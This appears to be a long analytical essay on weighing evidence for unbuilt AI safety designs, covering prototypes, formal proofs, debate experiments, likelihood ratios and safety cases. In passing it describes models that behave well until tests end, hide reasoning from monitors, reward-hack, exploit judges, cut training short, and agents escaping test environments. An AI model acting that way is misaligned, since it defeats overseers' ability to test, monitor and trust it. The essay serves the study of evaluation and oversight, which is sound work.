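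The memo is less useful as a test of which designs will work. Rickover stood to benefit from the contrast, because his own first reactor had started up about two months earlier. Being late and over budget is also little evidence of merit, since failed projects can be both. The academic designers eventually turned out to be right about the fuel. An editor's note on the memo says that reactors now exceed 60,000 megawatt-days per ton in hot, high-pressure water.

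The history of the metal covering shows that a judgement on paper can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Bovey's *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959* reports that zirconium seemed to absorb too many neutrons until a physicist found in 1947 that most of the absorption came from an impurity, hafnium. The United States produced about 86 pounds of zirconium in 1948, at $135 to $235 a pound. By 1955 the government had contracts for 2.2 million pounds a year at $4.80 to $8.00 a pound, so a cost estimate for a zirconium reactor based on 1948 prices would have been far too high. After engineers had chosen a zirconium alloy for a power station, tests revealed that it tended to take up hydrogen from hot water, and that the nickel in the alloy made this worse.

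Building a system did not always settle whether it was practical. Rickover's programme also developed a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, ran a full-scale version on land, and put another in the submarine Seawolf, which went to sea in 1957. Two years later, after repeated maintenance problems with the sodium, the Navy replaced the submarine's reactor with a water-cooled one.

The comparison with AI holds better for claims that a design can be built and will perform well than for claims that it is safe. Engineers can find corrosion by inspecting the metal, but a bad definition of harm can go unnoticed until somebody meets a case it omits. Another difference is that a reactor can't be built until somebody provides uranium and a site, while a small version of an AI design may need only a computer and some time.

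### What a missing prototype shows

The cheaper a prototype would have been to build, the more its absence counts against the design. In the table, "workable" means that the design can be built and would do its job at small scale. An unworkable design can also have a prototype, one that runs but does the job badly. The percentages are guesses, chosen so that a prototype is always four times as likely to exist for a workable design as for an unworkable one.

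| What a prototype would take | Chance that one exists, if workable | Chance that one exists, if unworkable | Likelihood ratio of having none | A 50% chance of being workable becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer, one month | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| A team, two years | 20% | 5% | 0.84 | 46% |
| A national programme | 1% | 0.25% | 0.99 | 49.8% |

A working prototype would support the proposal equally in every row, with a ratio of 4. The lack of one counts against the proposal only when a prototype would have been easy to build.

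Building a system can require techniques that nobody has invented yet. The assistance game, for example, existed only in toy versions until Laidlaw and colleagues developed AssistanceZero. Anyone who had taken the lack of a prototype as proof that the idea was unworkable would have been wrong. The lack of a small prototype also means little if the builders have gone straight to a large one. Rickover did this to save time, skipping the usual small prototype and demonstration plant, according to a history from Idaho National Laboratory.

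Proposers may have other reasons for not building the system, such as a lack of money or a fear that it would be dangerous. A reason excuses the lack of a working system to the extent that it would apply equally to a good design and a bad one. Lack of money meets this test when the system would be expensive to build. Danger is a good reason not to connect the gated planner to a chemical plant, but a poor reason not to run it in a simulated parcel depot.

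It also matters whether anyone has tried to build the system. If a team worked on a prototype for a year and gave up, that is a worse sign for the proposal than if the team had never started, and the team may not disclose it.

### What coding agents have changed

Testing even a simple idea used to be expensive. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 an idea before computing costs. Language models can now do much of this work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated system that implements hundreds of AI-written ideas in parallel. On one of its two research problems, the initial training of a language model, the system ran more than 90% of the ideas written by two Claude 4.5 models. Bansal and colleagues had three newer models write and implement 288 ideas, and excluded only 19 because of failed runs or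 unusable forecasts.

An idea can be run without being tested fairly. In some of Bansal and colleagues' runs, a model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished, and fell back on a trivial prediction. Both studies gave the models a research problem with a score to improve. The models could probably build much of a small gated planner, but this is a guess because neither study asked them to build a new safety design from a description.

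The guess is more likely to be right for some parts of the system than for others. The language model already exists, and so does a verifier good enough for the published test. A coding agent could probably write the simulated depot and connect the parts within days. It could also draft the depot's rules about harm, as a language model did for the airline in Soteria, and a person could check them.

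In a quickly built prototype, the world model is the part most likely to make the test unfair. The easiest way to predict what happens in a simulated depot is to use the simulator itself, whose predictions are always correct. A prototype built that way would run well but reveal nothing about prediction errors. A fair test would need a world model learned from observing the depot, which would take longer to build but still be a modest project.

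Coding agents help much less with the full design. Building a world model that covers any plan a language model might write is an unsolved research problem, so writing code faster does little to help. A general definition of harm also requires people to decide what they care about. So in late 2026, the lack of a depot-sized gated planner should count quite heavily against a claim that the design is ready to build, but the lack of a full one should count for very little.

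Prototypes are also weaker evidence when they are easy to build. If agents can get something running for 80% of workable designs and 60% of unworkable ones, a prototype has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, compared with 4 in the table. Letting outsiders test the prototype restores much of its value as evidence, because an unworkable design is far more likely to run than to pass a month of their testing.

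## What can be checked before a system is built

A reader who cannot run the gated planner can still look for faults in it using six kinds of check that need only the description or some of the parts. Roughly from least to most effort, they are internal consistency, known impossibility results, proofs, tests of single components, simulation, and predictions written down in advance. Predictions take only minutes to write, but they come last because somebody has to run something to test them.

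### Contradictions and impossible promises

A reader can check a proposal's consistency by comparing the proposer's documents. Suppose the gated planner's patent describes a verifier that compares predicted effects with a stored list of forbidden ones, while the proposer promises on the website that the system will protect against dangers nobody has foreseen. A fixed list can't do that, so at least one document is wrong about the design. A contradiction like this can be enough to reject a proposal quickly. Finding none is only weak evidence that the design would work, because many consistent designs would not.

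Some proposals promise something that a theorem shows is impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine whether every program will eventually stop running. The plan "Run program P, and open the chlorine valve if it stops" is harmful exactly when P stops, so a verifier that judged every such plan correctly would do what Turing proved impossible. If plans can contain arbitrary programs, the gated planner cannot both block every harmful plan and pass every harmless one. It can still block every plan that it fails to prove harmless, but this makes it less useful.

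People also read too much into these theorems. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, answers an argument by Alfonseca and colleagues. They argue that nobody can show a superintelligence to be safe, because it could run any program and nobody can establish the safety of arbitrary programs. CSER replies that similar reasoning would make every program unpredictable, yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable.

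### What a proof establishes

Suppose the gated planner controls a cart in a parcel depot. In the designers' mathematical model, the cart travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and shares the floor with people who never move faster than 3 metres per second. The cart takes one second to stop and travels 1 metre in that time, while a person travels at most 3 metres. A cart that brakes as soon as anyone comes within 4 metres will therefore stop before they can touch it.

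This short proof covers every path a person could take, including paths no tester would think of, which 3,000 trials could never do. But it is a proof about the model, and the depot could still be dangerous for three reasons:

- The specification may leave out some of the harm. It forbids collisions with a moving cart, and a heavy parcel that slides off onto someone's foot isn't one.
- The world model may be wrong. On a wet floor the brakes might manage only 1 metre per second squared. The cart then needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop, a person can cover 6 metres, and the safe distance is 8 metres.
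- The built system may not match the design. If the installer fits a sensor that detects people only at 3 metres, the proof describes some other cart.

Computers can check the steps of a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) stress in *Provably safe systems* that finding a proof can be very hard while checking one is easy, and they mention a 300-line checker. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. A checker would catch a mistake in the cart's arithmetic, but it can't detect that the floor is wet. People must still decide whether the formal statement means what they intended and whether its assumptions hold. Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions.

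### Provably safe and guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to everything a dangerous AI might use. Their chips would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance, and their DNA synthesis machines would operate only with a proof of safety. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code, because the insides of neural networks look too messy to verify. People would control the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, arguing that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that he means harm that the laws of physics make impossible.

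Dalrymple and colleagues make a more modest claim. Their guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and they rank possible world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. They also show how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

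(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

over *n* steps. With *ε* at one in 1,000, that is 97% for a 30-step plan but only 37% for a 1,000-step plan. A 99.9% guarantee over 1,000 steps would need an *ε* of about one in a million, and somebody would have to measure it.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the landing fail, but no guarantee that it would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

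In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof that relies on a world model hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time listing the threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem. He speaks as someone who likes formal verification and has maintained a widely used software-testing tool.

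A co-author of the position paper answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, mainly by arguing that a model can be vague as long as it is right. The cart's proof needs only a limit on how fast people can move, not a forecast of where they will walk. A monitor can check for signs that the model is failing, such as a cart that brakes too slowly, and hand control to a simpler backup. A commenter on the reply calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both correct and informative, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection to monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that the monitor checks. The objection to cautious models is stronger, because if the model allows that somebody might get hurt whatever the cart does, the verifier must block every plan.

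In the dispute over DNA, whether a proof is feasible depends on the exact claim. Dickson argues that proving a virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years, when a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. The reply proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell, and blocking the virus if so. That is a far smaller problem, but the check would also block some useful gene therapies and miss sequences that do harm without a virus. Another commenter pointed out that Dickson had left out more limited proposals, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens.

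Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, accurate enough models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it passes. The attacker's model might also be one that no human could audit.

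The reply recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other fields with solid science behind them, not for chatbots. It doesn't promise complete safety or a way to give an advanced system good goals. The case for more research is strong within those limits, but Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that the approach is the "only path" goes well beyond them.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA's £59 million programme has moved towards the problems where proofs work best. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for it. He thought that probably no applicant would succeed, and he expected AI companies to produce many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It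 is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, and it is due to end in late 2027.

There is good evidence that software proofs can work. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified software held up under sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The main difficulty has been labour, which grows quickly with the size of the program, though AI may reduce it. But engineers can describe software far more exactly than a depot or a human body, because they write it. Even if all eight projects succeed, the gated planner will still need a definition of harm and a world model.

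### Parts, simulations and predictions

The world model is the part of the gated planner that most needs testing. Its designers could record a depot for two months, train the model on the first month, and have it predict the second month. They would need to compare its score with a baseline, because so little changes in a depot from one second to the next that a program that always predicts "no change" might be right 95% of the time. A world model that scored 96% would then have learned very little. The designers should also score rare events, such as a dropped parcel, separately, because any harm is likely to occur during them.

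Simulation takes more work, but it can show how the parts behave together. It cannot show the effect of anything the simulation leaves out. The reply to the critics mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, but matches against real opponents showed that an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Until someone compares the simulated depot with a real one, nobody knows what the simulation is missing.

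A written prediction stops proposers from redefining success afterwards. The gated planner's designers could publish the prediction that the depot version will pass at least 95% of harmless plans and none of 300 harmful plans written by outsiders. Suppose a workable design would meet that target 60% of the time and an unworkable one 5% of the time. Meeting the target then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.05, or 12, and missing it has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42. The prediction "The system will perform well" has a ratio close to 1, because proposers can nearly always find some sense in which it came true.

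### AI safety via debate

Debate is an unusual safety proposal because researchers have spent eight years testing its parts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents would argue in short turns, a person would decide which had given the most true and useful information, and training would reward the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

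"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal, in which two agents argue before a judge, with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose one agent claims that White can force a win in an enormous board game. A full proof would need an answer to every possible defence, far more than a judge could read. In a debate, the opponent picks one defence, the first agent answers it, and the judge follows a single line of play. If the claim is false, some defence refutes it, and a perfect opponent will choose that one. With perfect play on both sides, an efficient judge can settle every question in the class PSPACE, whereas a judge who checks an answer directly can settle only those in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

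Real agents don't play perfectly, and an honest one might need an infeasible amount of computation to make its case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computation is limited. This is an advance, but the theorem shows only that a good honest strategy exists, and training might not produce it. Later theoretical work addressed obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning that contain an error neither side can easily locate. It also showed that a judge with consistent biases could let a dishonest debater win.

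Experiments with people and language models have given less clear-cut results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier ones. When the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence from the text, not from exposing errors.

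In their own experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar science. Each human judge read one debate and chose between two statements before and after reading it. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows the results beside those of the 2018 experiment, in which a simple program had to identify an image from a few pixels.

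| Judge | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Program shown 4 pixels (Irving and colleagues) | 48% | 85% |
| Program shown 6 pixels (Irving and colleagues) | 59% | 89% |
| Individual people (Carro and colleagues) | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes (Carro and colleagues) | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85% | 79% |

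People's accuracy was 51% before consultancy and 49% after, so the improvement with debate probably came from hearing both sides. But after debate, individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The exact percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right at the end, which is not clearly better than chance. The fall in Sonnet 4's score could also be due to chance. In most settings with model judges, debate did not produce a gain comparable to the one for people.

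*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why model judges vary so much. A stronger model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, debate made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

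Before relying on a new pair of models, a developer could measure both parts of that condition and write down a prediction of whether debate will help. Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis, and they found it in the same five pairings they use to illustrate it, so it needs to be tested on new pairings.

Researchers have also begun to train models by debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found the first evidence that this reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

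The full safety claim remains untested. It requires that training produces honest debaters, that nobody can win with obfuscated arguments, and that both still hold when the debaters are far more capable than any available judge. Debate is even harder to test on questions of value, because nobody can compute a judge's accuracy on subjective questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used such questions, and "Does this plan count as harm?" is often one too. As with AssistanceZero, the evidence that the method can be useful is much better than the evidence that it would keep a very capable system safe.

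### How one funder chooses

Funders have to decide long before such evidence exists. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, launched in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI do what people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the first grants. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants worked with its staff on their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would help. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

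None of the five criteria covers whether a proposed system would be safe. Feasibility here means that the team can do the research, not that the system would work. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for an AI it describes as safe by design, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The grant is evidence that reviewers found the project worth trying, but it is much weaker evidence for the safety claim, especially because specialists in the ideation study were poor at predicting which written ideas would succeed.

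A funder can reasonably fund a project that will probably fail. If each of the 60 projects had an independent 5% chance of a major result, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single design needs much better odds than 5%, so the evidence that justified an Alignment Project grant may not be enough for them.

### If the first failure could be the last

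Some people think that asking for a prototype is the wrong standard for the most capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and the researcher John Wentworth, have argued versions of this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, someone will run an AI system that could do lasting damage to the whole world and prevent people from correcting it.
2. If that system has the wrong aims, its first serious failure may be irreversible, so nobody will get to study the failure and fix the design.
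3. Tests on weaker systems can't settle whether it will fail. Weaker systems lack the dangerous abilities, and a capable one might behave well until it no longer has to.
4. A prototype is therefore either too weak to settle the question or as dangerous as the real system.
5. So confidence has to come from understanding the design before anyone runs it.

If the first four premises are true, the conclusion follows for a system of that kind. The argument doesn't support a design that nobody understands. Proposers sometimes say that their system is too dangerous to test, then ask others to believe in it as if it had passed a good test. But the argument removes one source of evidence without supplying another, so it makes an untested design harder to believe in. Small prototypes are still useful, because if a design fails in a weak system, there is little reason to trust it in a strong one.

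People who trust experiments on weaker systems mostly dispute the first three premises. They expect abilities to grow gradually, so that dangerous behaviour first appears in clumsy, correctable forms. They also expect the first very capable system to face others of similar ability and people who have prepared for it, so one failure need not be final. They can deliberately train small models to deceive and find out which tests detect the deception. They can also point out that reasoning without experiments has a poor record. For example, engineers who designed reactors only on paper did not foresee how metal would behave in hot water.

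Those who reject the prototype standard need to name the failure that weaker systems cannot show, explain why those systems cannot show it, and give an argument for their own design that others can check line by line. The cart's proof is a modest example of such an argument, since anyone can see that it depends on the brakes and the floor. The possibility that a system might deceive us is a reason for caution about every design, including theirs.

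Researchers who test a safety method on weaker systems need to show that their results carry over to stronger ones. Suppose a method has worked on five successive generations of models. If these count as five independent trials, the chance of failure on the sixth could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Experimenters could use such a trend to predict how often their method will fail on the next generation, and publish the prediction before they test it.

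## Combining the evidence into one judgement

The gated planner comes with a patent, a workshop talk, a refereed paper, a test of its verifier and a recorded demonstration. Anyone deciding what to do about it must combine these into one judgement without counting the same fact more than once.

The table compares the main kinds of evidence. Its fourth column refers to the five claims that proposals conflate: that the design is coherent, that someone can build it, that it performs as well as its rivals, that it is safe in the conditions tested, and that it stays safe when the system or the conditions change.

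| Evidence | Who checked | What they checked | Claims it bears on | How it usually misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed paper | A few specialists | Whether the argument and the reported tests look sound | Coherence | Readers take acceptance of one paper as approval of the whole system |
| Workshop talk | The organisers, and sometimes referees | Whether the work would interest the audience | Coherence, slightly | "Presented at" a famous conference sounds like acceptance by it |
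| Patent | A patent examiner | Novelty, non-obviousness, usefulness and an adequate description | Coherence and whether someone can build it, both slightly | A legal right sounds like proof that the invention works |
| Authors' own experiment | The authors | One part or version, on cases they chose | Safety in the tested conditions; performance against rivals, if there is a baseline | Easy cases and unreported failures |
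| Independent replication | People with no stake in the result | Whether the result holds in their hands | The same claims as the original; lasting safety, if the conditions are new | A rerun of the same code repeats its bugs |
| Demonstration | Usually nobody but the makers | The cases they show | Whether someone can build it | Editing and hand-picked cases |
| Testable prototype | Anyone who runs it | The whole design at small scale | Whether someone can build it; performance; safety in the tested conditions | People assume that a larger version will behave the same way |

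Only independent replication under new conditions provides evidence about lasting safety. A proposal can therefore have a lot of evidence behind it but almost none for lasting safety, the claim that matters most.

### Multiplying the ratios

A reader can combine the evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios, provided each piece of evidence adds something new. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The calculation needs one precise claim, which here is that the gated planner's verifier will pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful plans, even after someone has trained the language model to fool it. All the numbers below are assumed.

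The reader expects most filters to fail against that sort of attack, and so starts with odds of 1 to 49, a probability of 2%. The patent gets a ratio of 1.05, because the examiner never tested the verifier. The talk gets 1.2 and the paper's acceptance gets 2. The clean result on 3,000 simulated plans also gets only 2, because nobody wrote those plans to fool the verifier. The recording gets 1, since the makers could film a few successful runs whether or not the claim was true. Then

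1/49 × 1.05 × 1.2 × 2 × 2 = 5.04/49 ≈ 0.103,

and odds of 0.103 to 1 are a probability of about 9%.

### Evidence that repeats itself

That 9% is probably too high. The referees accepted the paper after reading about the 3,000 plans, and the organisers may have invited its author because of the same result. The rule for combining two pieces of evidence, A and B, is

ratio(A and B) = ratio(A) × ratio(B, given A).

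So the reader has to estimate how much more likely referees who had already seen a clean result would be to accept the paper if the claim were true than if it were false. If the result was their only reason for accepting it, they would be equally likely to accept it in both cases, and the ratio is 1. The same applies to the talk. Without the acceptance and the talk, the combined ratio is 1.05 × 2 = 2.1, which raises the probability from 2% to only about 4%.

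The true figure may lie between 4% and 9%, because referees sometimes check parts of a paper themselves. If a referee worked through the verifier's mathematics, we might multiply the odds after the experiment by a further 1.3 for acceptance, which would give a probability of about 5%. Published reviews would show whether this happened.

Kaur's paper on red-teaming gives the general principle that relabelling, aggregating or reformatting a test result cannot increase the evidence in it. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. A talk about an experiment, a press release about the talk and a news story about the press release therefore contain no more evidence than the experiment.

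Different tests can also share a weakness. Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested and follows one policy throughout, such as behaving well until the tests are over. Ten clean results may then be little better evidence of safety than one because, as Kaur points out, they all depend on that policy and together can't reveal more about the model's safety than the policy does.

Kaur counts a replication as independent only if testers start again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed, and reuse nothing from the earlier run. Suppose an outside team spends a week training the language model to get harmful plans approved, and none gets through. If 60% of verifiers that meet the claim would pass this test, and 6% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the probability rises from 4% to 30%. If a harmful plan does get through, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.94,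 or 0.43, and the probability falls to 1.8%, slightly below the reader's starting probability.

A reader who counted the talk and the acceptance in full would give the claim a 51% chance of being true after the successful replication. They would think it more likely true than false only because they had counted one experiment three times.

### Other starting points

The prior is the least certain number in the calculation, so the next table repeats the calculation with four different priors. The last column also uses a ratio of 4 instead of 10 for the replication.

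| Starting probability | With patent and experiment | With talk and acceptance counted in full | Patent, experiment and replication (ratio 10) | Patent, experiment and replication (ratio 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 19% | 36% | 70% | 48% |
| 25% | 41% | 63% | 88% | 74% |

Anyone who initially gives the claim a 10% chance or less of being true should still think it more likely false than true on the proposers' present evidence, even if they count that evidence too generously. The replication is stronger evidence than the patent and the experiment combined, whether its likelihood ratio is 10 or 4. Leaving out the patent only lowers the probability from 30% to 29%.

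The final probability depends heavily on how often the reader assumes filters like this one resist attack. After the same successful replication, one reader is at 10% and another at 88%, even though they agree about the evidence. They would do better to look up how similar filters have performed than to argue about the gated planner.

### Why the figure belongs to one claim

The 30% applies only to the verifier. For the whole planner to be safe in a parcel depot, the world model must also predict harm accurately and the definition of harm must cover what can go wrong there. Suppose that, given a good verifier, there is a 20% chance that the world model is good enough, and that, given both, there is a 10% chance that the definition is. The probability that all three are good enough is

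0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.6%.

Even if the verifier were certain to work, the figure would be only 2%.

The ratios also depend on the claim. The patent's ratio was 1.33 for the claim that the design is coherent, and 1.05 for the claim that the verifier resists attack. Someone who gives a 30% chance that "the gated planner works" has probably applied a figure calculated for one claim to another.

### Safety cases

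Multiplying ratios combines several pieces of evidence about one claim. Safety engineers more often have to combine claims about different parts of a system, with a different kind of evidence for each, and they do this in a safety case. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure:

- A **claim** is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The verifier passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful plans under attack."
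- The **evidence** is whatever establishes the relevant facts, such as the record of a week of failed attacks.
- The **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it would have to show that the outside team attacked at least as skilfully as anyone the planner will meet in use.

The evidence can come from tests, proofs, experts, or experience of the system in use. Proposers usually supply the claim and the evidence but leave the reader to guess the argument connecting them.

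An early account of how this could work for advanced AI came from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. On their definition, a safety case has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. They propose six steps:

1. Define the whole system, including the people who run it, and the decision about where to use it.
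2. List the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting.
4. Divide the system into smaller ones.
5. Show that each smaller system is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that interactions between them are unlikely to cause one.

For the gated planner, the clean result on 3,000 plans supports the fifth step, but only for the verifier. The sixth step has no evidence, because nobody has run the parts together. The patent doesn't support any step, since none of them depends on whether the design is new. A reader can make this outline for an unbuilt system in an hour and use it to see what evidence to ask the proposers for.

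Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause the bad outcome in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the safeguards would prevent the AI from causing it. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI could cause it but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on other AI systems, shown to be credible, to judge that the AI is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in this order as AI becomes more powerful.

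The gated planner relies on a control argument, since its designers admit that the language model might write a harmful plan. Clymer and colleagues say that such arguments should assume that some models and users will pursue the most damaging strategy they can find. Testing the verifier on plans that nobody wrote to fool it therefore gives the wrong kind of evidence, however many plans are tested.

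In a safety case, small doubts about individual claims also add up. If safety depends on ten claims and each is 95% likely, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A safety case can therefore look convincing on every page and still be a poor reason to deploy a system. Kaur suggests that a safety case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than its evidence could jointly support, although she isn't sure this idea would work in practice.

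### Why AI makes safety cases harder

Engineers developed safety cases for machines whose parts they understood. Lee and colleagues point out that an aircraft's control system gives the same output for the same input, and its safety case stays largely valid until the design changes. An AI product may depend on another company's language model, which that company can update without notice. If the gated planner relied on such a model, an update could make its safety case out of date.

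Tests alone can't establish safety when failures must be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that the most critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. Engineers therefore combine tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for today's AI. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

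Bloomfield and Rushby would surround the AI with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes, and place as little trust as possible in the AI itself. The gated planner partly follows this advice, because a conventional program checks what the language model writes. But they warn that guards often need AI to perceive their surroundings. The verifier relies on a trained world model to predict what each plan would do, so its safety case still depends on a component that nobody fully understands.

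### OpenAI's position on training

A safety case usually supports a decision to put a system into use. In September 2026, after its agents had escaped their test environments, OpenAI proposed applying the idea earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

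The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review the documents and that each could veto the run. They would include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

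By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before each move, from research to internal use and then to release. This is OpenAI's description of its own practice, and outsiders can't judge from it how good the safety cases are.

### When developers write the argument

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them want the system to pass. Even an honest writer who sets out to show that a system is safe will notice reasons to think so and overlook reasons not to, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

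Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that assessors may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave had a similar concern when he analysed the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a military aircraft. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that assessors would concentrate on how the system could fail.

Clymer and colleagues want the developer to write a safety case and a competent outside team to write a risk case. The two sides would respond to each other several times, partly in person, before an assessor decided. Regulators could pay for the outside team so that at least as much expert effort went into finding faults as into denying them. Auditors would keep monitoring the system afterwards and withdraw approval if the safety case no longer held.

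This is the best of the proposed remedies, because it gives somebody a reason to look for what the developer missed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments, and a developer has not shown that an argument is defensible if nobody has challenged it.

In its guidelines, OpenAI also asks for dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. Vetoes and pre-mortems are useful, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to finish the run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the power isn't limited to one level of management.

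On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, to complement its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

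These four claims are not independent. The third depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model could hide its reasoning, a record with no attempts would be weak evidence that there had been none. Giving each claim its own ratio and multiplying the four would be the same mistake as doing so for the gated planner's talk and paper.

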